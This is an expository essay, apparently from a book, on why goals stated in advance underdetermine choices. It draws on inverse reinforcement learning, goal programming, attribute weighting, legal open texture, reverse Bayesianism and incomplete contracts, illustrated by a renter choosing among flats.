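In the examples so far, a single choice leads directly to an outcome. Often one action only makes others possible, which makes it harder to tell what a person wants. Suppose an observer sees the renter take the train to work every morning, although there is a bus. She may like the ride because she can read, or she may not care about the ride and like the café at the station. While the café stays where it is, the observer will predict her behaviour correctly with either explanation. If the café moves to the bus stop, the observer will expect her to keep taking the train under the first explanation and to switch to the bus under the second.

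Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which is the inference of goals from behaviour, has made this precise. The observer models the situation as a set of states and the actions available in each. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the observer assumes that the agent, a person or a machine, cares about the sum of present and future rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. They suppose that the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action, π(a|s), and how likely each action is to lead to each next state, T(s′|s, a). Even so, the behaviour fits the reward function

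f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

for *any* choice of the numbers v(s), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Here λ measures how random the choices are, and γ how much the agent cares about the future. Each v(s) is the value of being in state s, counting everything that may follow. The observer is free to move value between an action and the state it leads to, as with the train ride and the café.

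Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The observed action frequencies in each state sum to one, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite problems to much more general spaces of states and actions.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that such ambiguity is often harmless. It does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, and they usually do when the only aim is to work out what the agent should do in the same environment.

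Reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment may recommend different actions in another, even if the change is small. For example, if the reward for taking a train depends on whether it is on time, and it is on time on half of all days, an observer can at best infer the average reward of taking it, say 5. That fits a reward of 10 for punctual days and 0 for late ones, but it also fits 0 and 10, or 1000 and −990. If the railway improves and 60% of trains are on time, the average becomes 6, 4 or 204 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of the outcomes have changed at all, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the actions whatever average rewards one chooses.

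Common sense excludes most of these, since hardly anyone prefers late trains, but the observer did not get that information from watching her. The result also requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, whereas rewards in Cao and colleagues' model depend only on the state and the action.

An observer who can ask questions can learn more. According to Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between short sequences of events, such as "train, then late" and "train, then on time", can determine the reward for everything possible in the environment. This holds if people make mistakes in a particular way, choosing the worse sequence more often when the two are close in value. Perfectly accurate comparisons would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows *how much* better one sequence is.

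Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choice, because he doesn't know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome, scored from 0 to 1. It has learned correctly what each treatment does for ordinary patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. Then it has to treat patients whose blood pressure is good only because of a second drug. Its experience fits different beliefs about why blood pressure and outcome are correlated. Depending on which belief it holds, it may expect one treatment to score anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than the other. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can exclude at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if he can exclude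 all but one. This system is neither, because the observer can't exclude either treatment. He would have a better chance of excluding one if good blood pressure had been more common among the ordinary patients.

### Choosing what to observe

If moving the café makes the two theories about the renter give different predictions, watching her after the move will show which is right. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can determine an agent's reward function by seeing its behaviour in two environments where the reward function is the same but actions have sufficiently different consequences. The reward function is determined up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. It can even be enough for the agent to care about the future more in one environment than in the other.

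Behaviour reveals more about a reward function in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different arrangements. A learner who sees optimal behaviour in one can infer a reward function that works in both. Learning in the other leaves the reward function ambiguous, which can lead to mistakes in the first.

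*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches an expert. The method first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then always selects the environment whose demonstrations would add most to what the learner already knows. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

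The learner also did better in environments it had never seen. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set, its worst-case loss across 1000 of these new environments was about a third lower than that of the learner that took the environments in turn. Careful selection helped only a little when the available environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. The simulated worlds were small and the experts behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the gains with human demonstrators could be smaller.

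Villin and colleagues also prove a two-part bound on the loss in a new environment. The first part is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The second depends on aspects of the reward function that matter in the new environment but did not affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in the available environments do not reduce it. For example, an observer who has only seen the renter travel by train and bus can watch her for years without learning how much she values a safe cycle route.

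The observer might still learn something from the renter's neighbours. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool the behaviour of many agents who have different rewards in the same environment. They assume that all these rewards are combinations of a few common patterns, so not every agent has to visit every state, as long as others do. If the renter's tastes combine the same patterns, the observer can use the choices of people who cycle to estimate what she would think of the route.

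## What goes wrong with targets, weights and requirements set before the options are known?

Incomplete goals fail by leaving choices open. Goals can also fail by picking out a flat the renter would turn down as soon as she compared it with the others. Adding one flat is often enough to cause this. The next example returns to the original five flats, without U, V and W.

### Targets that are too easy or too hard

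Suppose she writes down targets of 1200 euros and 40 minutes. The best-known method of choosing by targets is goal programming, developed by the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper. According to González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, it grew out of a 1955 paper on a pay formula for executives at General Electric. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, describe goals as conditions to meet "as closely as possible". Let fᵢ(x) be the level of option x on attribute i, and tᵢ the target. The method splits the difference into an amount below the target, nᵢ, and an amount above it, pᵢ:

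fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ, with nᵢ ≥ 0 and pᵢ ≥ 0

For rent and commuting time, only the amounts above the target are unwelcome. The method therefore looks for the flat with the lowest value of

W₁p₁/K₁ + W₂p₂/K₂

where the W's say how much each goal matters and the K's put euros and minutes on a common scale. González-Pachón and Romero suggest using the targets as the K's, which turns every miss into a percentage.

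P misses the commuting target by 15 minutes, S misses the rent target by 50 euros, and T misses it by 300. Q and R meet both targets, so they score zero. Flat X then comes on the market at 1150 euros, with a 35-minute commute. It also scores zero, although R is 50 euros cheaper and 5 minutes closer to work. A computer that stops at the first flat with a score of zero may return X.

Accepting X because it is good enough by her own account would be satisficing, which makes sense mainly because it saves the effort of looking further. Here R is already on the list, so that reason doesn't apply. X would be as good as R only if she didn't care at all about savings beyond her targets, and few renters are indifferent to 600 euros a year.

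González-Pachón and Romero think that critics of goal programming exaggerated the problem, because simple repairs exist. Masud and Hwang's repair adds a final step that picks, from the options with the best score, the one with the largest total margin inside the targets. X is 50 euros and 5 minutes inside the targets and R is 100 euros and 10 minutes inside, so this step eliminates X. Q is 200 euros inside one target and exactly on the other. If the step adds the margins as percentages of the targets, R beats Q by 33 to 17. If it simply adds euros to minutes, Q beats R by 200 to 110. Both methods eliminate X, but the choice between Q and R depends on a trade-off rate between euros and minutes that her targets didn't specify.

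Targets can also be too ambitious. If she hopes for 800 euros and 10 minutes, every flat misses both targets. With fixed K's, the targets then have no influence on the choice. Lowering the rent target by another 100 euros adds the same amount to every flat's score, so the method chooses exactly as a weighted sum of rent and commute would. Measuring the misses in percentages makes the targets matter again. One percent of her rent target is 8 euros and one percent of her commuting target is a tenth of a minute, so if both goals matter equally, a minute counts as much as 80 euros and the method chooses T. With a target of 5 minutes, a minute would have counted as much as 160 euros, even though she only meant the commuting target to express that she would love to live near work.

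Another common version is lexicographic, so the second goal only breaks ties on the first. If rent comes first and her target is 900 euros, only P meets it, and her commuting target has no effect on the choice. González-Pachón and Romero report that this happens often in practice. Amador and Romero checked more than twenty published applications, and all but one had at least one priority level that could not affect the result. Over a quarter of all the goals had no effect, though the people who set them presumably expected them to.

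The engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki found a way to deal with both kinds of target. His achievement function, the subject of *A mathematical basis for satisficing decision making*, measures how far an option is from the targets but keeps rewarding improvements after it has met them. In a simple form, it looks for the option with the lowest value of

max over i of wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − tᵢ)

With targets of 1200 euros and 40 minutes, and a minute counted as 10 euros, Q scores 0, X scores −50 and R scores −100, so R wins with the lowest score. If no flat meets both targets, the same formula selects the one whose largest miss is smallest.

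The formula still needs the w's, and the renter still has to choose the targets. Miettinen points out in the lecture slides *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* that people who set their hopes beforehand don't necessarily know how realistic they are. With an achievement function, the renter can reach practically any Pareto-optimal option by moving the targets, and interactive methods use this to let her revise them after seeing where they lead. But this also means she has little reason to treat her first targets as authoritative.

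### Weights that change their meaning

Now suppose only Q and R are on offer, and she has given rent a weight of 0.4 and commuting 0.6. Analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. Q then gets 1 for rent and 0 for commuting, and R gets the reverse, so R wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Then Y comes on the market at 950 euros and 90 minutes. She has no interest in Y, but it changes both scales:

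| Flat | Rent score | Commute score | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

Q now wins, though neither Q nor R has changed and she has kept the same weights. With two flats, the commuting weight of 0.6 covered a range of 10 minutes, and her weights made a minute worth 15 euros. Adding Y widened the range to 60 minutes, and the same weights now make a minute worth only 3.75 euros. To keep a minute worth 15 euros, she would have to raise the commuting weight to 0.86 and lower the rent weight to 0.14. R would then win again, by 0.86 to 0.81.

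So weights on scales of this kind need to change whenever the range on offer changes. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) tested whether people make this change. They had students weight six attributes of apartments and of sites for gas plants, then weight them again after the range of one attribute had grown or shrunk. They told the students to take ranges into account, but only 19 of the 40 revised weights moved in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance, and only one was correct.

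Because the required changes were small, the researchers tried again with a problem they called absurdly simple. In the problem, three cars differed in gas mileage and weight, and mileage counted twice as much as weight. Someone then found a way to double every car's mileage. The best and worst mileage still scored 100 and 0, so mileage should now have counted four times as much as weight. Of the 34 students who were asked whether the importance given to each attribute should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer.

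Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people judge importance with some plausible range of options in mind, and see no reason to revise that judgment when a particular list has a wider or narrower range. I find this convincing, and it makes the students' answers look less foolish. "Commuting matters more to me than rent" is a sensible thing to say before seeing any flats, but it doesn't provide the number that the formula needs.

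Later studies found that people adjusted their weights more, but still too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, used an index that is 1 if people fully adjust their weights to the attribute ranges and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. The average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, which collects such results. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. People responded to the range in only one of them, which used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so participants had only the range to go by.

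The usual remedy is swing weighting. The renter imagines a flat with the worst rent and the worst commute on offer, 1100 euros and 90 minutes. She decides whether she would rather cut the rent to 950 euros or the commute to 30 minutes, gives the improvement she prefers 100 points, and rates the other in proportion. She values each minute saved at 15 euros, so the shorter commute is worth 900 euros to her and the lower rent is worth 150. She should therefore give the rent about 17 points. Dividing each score by the total gives the correct weights, 0.86 for the commute and 0.14 for the rent.

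Swing weighting only partly solves the problem. In the experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index, swing weights 0.62, and weights derived from trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. But trade-off questions can also bias the weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that when 336 people answered such questions about apartments, their weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both reduced the effect.

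Monat prefers what he calls global scales. For each attribute, the person names an excellent level and a terrible one, based on her experience and not on the current list of options, and then rates the attribute's importance directly. In one test, 42 people evaluated three cars. The Cavalier cost 100 dollars less than the Saturn, had slightly worse mileage and style, and performed no better. Swing weights ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn for six people, while global scales did so for none. But Monat designed the test to expose this weakness in swing weights, and the "correct" ranking was his own view of what a sensible buyer would think.

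Global scales do stop Y from interfering. If the renter's scales run from 600 to 1600 euros and from 0 to 100 minutes, and her weights make a minute worth 15 euros, R beats Q regardless of what else is for rent. If she had ended the commute scale at 160 minutes instead, the same weights would make a minute worth 9.4 euros, and Q would win. Her choice therefore depends on how bad a commute she happened to imagine. Writing down a rate in euros per minute is safer, because the rate doesn't refer to any range.

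Wrong weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment. Monat agrees that they often make no difference, and sees the main danger where options are nearly equal on a heavily weighted attribute. If that attribute is price, a tiny difference is stretched across the whole scale from 0 to 1 and can outweigh real differences on other attributes.

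### Flats that no fixed rate selects

A rate in euros per minute can still make a flat impossible to choose. Suppose Z joins the original five at 1180 euros and 27 minutes. No flat dominates it, since R is cheaper but farther away and S is closer but more expensive. Z costs 80 euros more than R and saves 3 minutes, so she should prefer it to R only if a minute is worth more than 26.7 euros to her. S costs 70 euros more than Z and saves 7 minutes, so she should prefer Z to S only if a minute is worth less than 10 euros, and no rate meets both conditions.

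*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on using a language model to help choose between conflicting objectives, gives the standard terms. An undominated option is supported if some weighted sum selects it, and unsupported otherwise. The original five flats are all supported because each further minute saved costs more than the last. The price per minute is 6.7 euros from P to Q, then 10, 15 and 31 euros for the later steps. Z breaks this pattern because the step to Z costs more per minute saved than the step after it.

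In a graph of rent against commute, flats with the same total lie on a straight line. Minimizing the total means sliding this line towards the corner with low rent and a short commute until it reaches the last flat. Z is on the side of the line between R and S that faces away from that corner, so the sliding line always passes Z before it has passed both R and S. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), which has to balance several objectives to identify groups of people who benefit most from a treatment, explains the limitation in the same way: straight lines cannot touch the parts of the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes) that curve inwards.

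None of this is a fault if her rate really is constant, because then Z isn't the best flat for her. It matters if the rate changes. Say her child's nursery closes 28 minutes after she leaves work. Each minute of commuting beyond 28 is as bad for her as paying 50 euros more a month, and each minute up to 28 only as bad as paying 5 more. Z then has the lowest total at 1315, followed by R at 1340 and S at 1350, and the other flats do worse. An additive function with a bend in its commuting scale at 28 minutes picks Z. An analyst who gave her a straight scale and asked only for weights has ruled out her best flat before the viewings begin.

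Adjusting the weights doesn't help, and a small adjustment can change the result abruptly. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) varied the weights step by step on a Pareto front that curves inwards along its whole length. The weighted sum switched from one endpoint to the other without selecting anything in between, while the other rules compared could select compromises. An engineer who thinks the first design too expensive and shifts the weights a little may get the cheapest one possible.

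One rule that can select Z, called a Chebyshev rule, scores each flat by its largest gap from an ideal flat instead of by the total of its gaps. The ideal flat has the lowest rent and the shortest commute on the market, 900 euros and 12 minutes, and each minute counts as 18 euros. Z's largest gap is 280 euros, in rent. R's is the equivalent of 324 euros, in commuting, and S's is 350 euros, in rent. Z wins because its largest gap is the smallest among the six flats. The rule's lines of equal score have a sharp corner, which can touch a Pareto front of any shape.

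The rule needs a tie-break, because a flat at 1180 euros and 25 minutes would tie with Z on the worst gap even though it dominates Z. Adding a small multiple of the sum of the gaps is enough. A more serious drawback is that the rule's ranking depends almost entirely on the largest gap. González-Pachón and Romero warn that the rule can lead to poor results overall, whereas a weighted sum can sacrifice one goal almost completely. They describe a mixture of the two, but then someone also has to choose the proportions. Being able to reach every option ensures that some setting leads to the right flat, but the renter still has to find that setting.

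A limit combined with a preference, such as "the cheapest flat within 28 minutes", can also select Z. Miettinen notes that every Pareto-optimal option can be selected by some instruction of this form, but that the limits may be hard to specify. If the renter had written 26 minutes, she would have got S and paid 70 euros more.

### Requirements and what they cannot express

Engineers who commission software rely on requirements more than anyone looking for a flat does, and they have worked out exactly what it means to satisfy them. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, takes the standard statement from a paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be the requirements and K what is known about the surroundings. The problem is to find a specification S, a description of the system to build, such that

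K, S ⊢ R, and K and S are consistent.

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from K and S. For example, the renter might require a journey of at most 45 minutes. She knows that trains run every 5 minutes and take 25 minutes, and that the office is 5 minutes from the station at the other end. Any flat within 10 minutes' walk of her own station then provably meets the requirement. Without the consistency condition, an impossible design would pass, because anything follows from a contradiction.

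Zave and Jackson also want the customer to confirm that the requirements cover everything she wants from the project. That is hard to do before she has seen any designs, and the proof still holds if she leaves something out.

Jureta also points out that if three specifications all satisfy the requirements, the definition gives no way to rank them, so all three count as optimal. He therefore considers a version with mandatory and optional requirements, in which a solution must meet all the mandatory ones and no rival may meet more of the optional ones. *Techne*, a requirements modelling language by Jureta, Borgida and colleagues, also adds preferences between requirements. In its example of an online music player, customers prefer a bitrate of at least 256 kilobits per second to one of at least 128, but they also want little buffering before the music starts, and the two wishes may conflict.

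Optional requirements bring the renter a little closer to a decision. Suppose that her mandatory limits are 1200 euros and 45 minutes, and that she would also like to pay at most 1000 euros and travel for at most 30 minutes. Only Q and R meet the mandatory limits, and each meets one of the optional ones. Techne would only show this in a table comparing the solutions. The renter would still have to choose between Q and R herself, or say which wish she cares about more.

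Cut-offs have a deeper limitation that more careful wording cannot remove. They judge each attribute separately, so the rent she will accept cannot depend on the length of the commute. Suppose she would take P because it is cheap, or S because it is close to work. To admit both, her rent limit must be at least 1250 euros and her commuting limit at least 55 minutes. But those limits also admit a flat that is as expensive as S and as far from work as P. Lowering either limit to exclude that flat would also exclude S or P. Weights, by contrast, are compensatory, which Sun and colleagues explain means that a good level on one attribute can offset a poor level on another.

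She could write conditional requirements, such as "at most 900 euros, or at most 1250 if the commute is under 25 minutes". This admits P and S and excludes the bad combination. It also excludes Q, which she would prefer to P at 11 euros a minute, so she needs another clause for flats like Q, and more clauses as other kinds of flat turn up. Or she could set a single limit on rent plus 11 euros for each minute of commuting. A limit of 1520 would admit P, Q, R and S and exclude T. But this limit already uses her trade-off rate, and she might as well use that rate to choose the best flat instead of merely an acceptable one.

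Cut-offs are the right tool when nothing can compensate for missing them. A renter who uses a wheelchair can rule out a fourth-floor flat without a lift, however cheap it is. A rent limit of 1200 euros is seldom so absolute. She may be able to afford 1500 but have set the limit at 1200 because she guessed that would get her a decent flat half an hour from work. If she guessed wrong, the limit is based on a mistake about the market, but she will enforce it as though it were something she wanted.

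## What if an option raises a consideration nobody had listed?

Suppose a sixth flat, L, is added to the original five, with a rent of 950 euros and a commute of 30 minutes. L has the same commute as R and costs 150 euros less, so it dominates R on rent and commute. With commuting time valued at 11 euros a minute, L's total is 1280 euros, the lowest of the six. The rent is low because the landlord is 84 and lives downstairs, and whoever takes the flat has to do his shopping, look in on him every evening and go down at night if he rings.

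The renter's formula was reliable only if nothing but rent and commuting time mattered to her. It had never occurred to her that a flat could come with a person to look after, so she hadn't simply forgotten to mention the duties, as she might forget to mention parking. She should take L only if the duties would burden her less than paying another 150 euros a month, and she has never had any reason to compare the two.

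### Does the aim already contain the answer?

In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates this problem with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart thinks the main issue is how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure, rather than whether the toy counts as a vehicle. The rule-makers hadn't settled that issue, because they hadn't thought of toy cars.

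Hart traces the problem to two handicaps. Rule-makers don't know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, which he calls ignorance of fact, so they haven't decided what they want in each one, which he calls indeterminacy of aim. When the toy car turns up, they have to choose between the competing interests, and their choice makes the original aim more definite. On this account, a renter who turns down L is deciding what her free evenings are worth, not discovering that her goals had ruled L out all along. From then on, her goal is fuller than the one she wrote down.

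More careful drafting would not have helped. Rule-makers can get certainty by fixing a definition, such as "anything with wheels and a motor", and applying it whatever happens, but Hart objects that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". The renter would do the same if she signed for L merely because it has the lowest total. *The Concept of Law* even treats some looseness in rules as an advantage, according to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, because it lets people interpret the rules reasonably in cases nobody foresaw.

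Unlisted considerations cause much less trouble for some rules than for others. A fixed rule against killing works well because very few circumstances make people see a killing differently, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Precautions against accidents are harder to fix in advance. Stopping to look and listen usually delays a driver only slightly, but even a slight delay may be dangerous if he is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The law therefore requires "reasonable care", and courts decide case by case what that means. Goals fixed in advance are safest where one consideration outweighs almost anything that could come with it, as a wheelchair user's need for a lift does.

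Lon Fuller thought Hart underrated the purpose behind a rule. In a 1958 reply to an earlier version of Hart's argument, Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but anyone who knows the law is meant to stop people from using the station as lodgings can see that it was aimed at the other man. Ronald Dworkin later went further and argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which judges can find by asking which principles best justify the law as a whole.

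On this view, the renter can decide about L from what she already wanted. She wanted a short commute partly to have time with her children in the evening. If looking in on the landlord takes half an hour, it takes as much of her time as another 15 minutes of commuting each way. At her rate, that time is worth 165 euros a month, even without counting weekends, which is more than she would save on rent.

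But the calculation treats half an hour with the landlord the same as half an hour on a train. She might enjoy his company, or she might lie awake listening for the bell. Responsibility for a frail old man is a separate consideration from time and money, and she can't work out how much she would mind it from her reasons for wanting a cheap flat near work. Fuller's example is persuasive because the purpose of the station law doesn't conflict with anything important in either man's case. In the park, quiet does conflict with the children's pleasure, and people can know that the rule was meant to protect quiet without knowing how much of it to give up. So a purpose can settle an unforeseen case when the case affects only things people already care about, and they already have rates for trading those things off. Otherwise Hart seems right that they still have a choice to make.

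### What carries over

The economist Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that, in standard consumer theory, even knowing all of a person's preferences among existing goods doesn't help predict her preferences once a new good appears. He proposed describing goods by their characteristics, as the renter does with rent and commuting time. Most new goods are then new combinations of familiar characteristics. This works for an ordinary new flat but not for L, which has a new characteristic.

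*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) offers a theory of what a person should keep when she becomes aware of something new. In later work, Karni and Vierø quote Lancaster's complaint and reply that their approach does provide some information about the new preferences. They define a state as a full description of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states, since each act could lead to either consequence. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the original four states splits in two.

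According to the theory, two things survive the discovery of a new consequence. The person ranks gambles over the old consequences as before, and the old states keep their relative probabilities. If π is her probability before the discovery and π* her probability after it, then

π*(s)/π*(s′) = π(s)/π(s′)

for any two old states s and s′ that she thought possible. An example from Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, shows what this means. A tenant who is wondering whether to buy a flat thinks that her present rent will either go up or not. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell. If she had given the two original possibilities 60% and 40%, and now thinks there is a 25% chance of a sale, they should fall to 45% and 30%, which keeps the ratio at three to two. In ordinary Bayesian learning, people rule out possibilities and scale up the rest. Here the tenant adds one and scales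 down the rest, hence the name.

The theory doesn't determine the 25%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities people start with either.

For goals, it matters more that the theory doesn't determine the value of a new consequence. The renter said earlier that S is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of R and a 10% chance of T, and she should still say so after hearing about L. But Karni and Vierø's axiom about gambles covers only consequences she already knew about. L could be better than R or worse than T, and any utility she gives it is consistent with all her earlier answers. She can be rational by their standards before and after the discovery, even though she can't work out from her old preferences where to rank L.

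Learning of a new possibility may change even the relative likelihoods of the old ones, which are supposed to carry over. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning a surprise party for him. An affair now seems less likely relative to his partner and best friend simply being warm friends.

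A new distinction can have the same effect as a new possibility. In another of their examples, a filmgoer doesn't know whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. It occurs to her that foreign films differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely.

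One defence splits such cases into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the party, which leaves the old ratios intact, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because no new evidence arrives between the steps. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but in that account people have to work out how their picture of the possibilities has changed before they can apply any rule for extending their beliefs to the new picture.

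Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that slight doubts about one's old beliefs can also change the ratios. Suppose a person is 90% confident in a theory on which two events are equally likely, and 10% confident in one on which the first event is twice as likely. She acts on whichever theory she thinks most probable. She then becomes aware of a new distinction, which can be added to her favourite theory in ten ways but to the other in only one. If she divides the 90% equally, each version of her favourite gets 9%, so she switches to the rival, which still has 10%. She would not have switched if she had averaged over all the theories, so the result depends on her acting on just one. More broadly, Schipper argues that a person who has just found out that her picture of the world was incomplete may have good reason to trust the rest of it less.

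Experiments haven't settled the matter. Schipper reports that Ma and Schipper tested whether people's attitudes to risk stay the same when they become aware of more outcomes, and could not reject the hypothesis that they do. But the participants only learned about additional outcomes in some lotteries. Schipper thinks reverse Bayesianism is less plausible for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. Moving in above the landlord could be one. After a few months the renter might find that she had been thinking of a flat as somewhere to sleep, and that she would now pay for good neighbours in any building. Then she might rank Q and R differently too, though nothing about them has changed.

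### Paying to keep options open

A person who can't foresee what she will want may still foresee that she might want something different. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how she can take account of this rationally. His theory is about preferences between menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. It requires two main conditions:

- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
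- If adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either.

Kreps proved that a person with a complete and transitive ranking of menus over finitely many options satisfies these conditions exactly when her ranking fits a formula of the form

V(M) = Σ max u(x, s),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes s, and the maximum over the options x in menu M. In other words, for each taste she might turn out to have, she counts the best option on the menu by that taste, and then she adds up the results.

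Say the renter can sign for R today or pay the agent a small fee to hold both R and L for two weeks while she gets to know the landlord. Her ranking fits these numbers:

| Flat | Value if she likes the duties | Value if she hates them |
|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 50 |
| L | 80 | 0 |

The menu containing only R is worth 50 + 50 = 100, and the one containing only L is worth 80 + 0 = 80, so she would take R if she had to choose today. But the menu with both is worth 80 + 50 = 130, so she should be willing to give something up to keep L available. If her goals had already settled that R is better, this would make no sense, because she would never choose L. So she can rationally prefer R today without treating the question as settled.

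In Kreps's theorem, very different lists of future tastes can fit the same ranking of menus. In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini largely removed this weakness by considering menus of lotteries. A person's choices between such menus determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. They don't determine how likely she thinks each taste is, because a likely taste with little at stake has the same effect on her choices as an unlikely one with a lot at stake.

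Neither theory requires her to be able to describe these tastes. Someone with only a vague feeling that she might change her mind can rank menus exactly like someone with a written list of the ways she might. The theories therefore apply widely, but they don't isolate anything special about the unforeseen. They also assume that she can name the options on each menu. Before L came on the market, she could not have compared a menu that included it with one that didn't. She could only have kept her search open in a general way, such as by taking R for three months instead of two years, and she would have had to guess how much that was worth.

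### Contracts that cannot mention everything

The lease for L might require "reasonable help" without saying what the tenant must do if the landlord breaks his hip. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on the observation that contracts don't provide for everything that may happen. They argued that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide what a contract leaves open, and that owning something largely means having that right.

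Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that unforeseen events need not cause this difficulty. They assume that the parties can't describe in advance what will happen but can foresee how much they might gain or lose, and with what probability. For example, the landlord and the renter might both expect some extra need to arise. Meeting it would cost her the equivalent of 120 euros a month and be worth either 200 or 80 euros to him. They want her to help only if it is worth 200. They can arrange this without knowing what the need will be, by agreeing that he may buy the extra help for 160 euros. He will then buy it only if it is worth 200 to him.

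The simple version works only if he can't use the clause to demand some other service that would cost her 500. To prevent this, the contract can require each of them to report what has happened, let the other challenge the report, and impose fines that make lying unprofitable. Maskin and Tirole showed that suitable arrangements of this kind let the parties do as well as if they could have described every event beforehand.

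Hart and Moore replied in the same year that the parties may be unable to avoid renegotiating. If a challenge ends with both paying a fine to an outsider, both would be better off abandoning the contract. Because they know this, the threat of the fine no longer deters them. Hart and Moore found that in sufficiently complicated situations, a contract may then achieve no more than having none. Philippe Aghion and colleagues added in 2012 that standard arrangements with reports and challenges can also fail if the parties have even slight doubts about what each other knows.

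Maskin and Tirole also assume that the parties know the possible gains and losses and that each can tell which one has occurred. This assumption matters more for someone choosing by her own goals. The renter doesn't know how burdensome the duties would be for her. If her aim is indeterminate in H. L. A. Hart's sense, no figure exists for her to report until she makes up her mind, even after she has read the lease.

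In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this literature to AI by comparing an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. In their example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its way, which the designer hadn't thought of, and the robot knocks it over. An employee with the same instructions would have walked around the vase, because law and custom fill the gaps in an employment contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way of drawing on the same norms. This would help much less with L than with the vase, because nearly everyone agrees about vases, but no custom determines how much a tenant should mind looking after her landlord.

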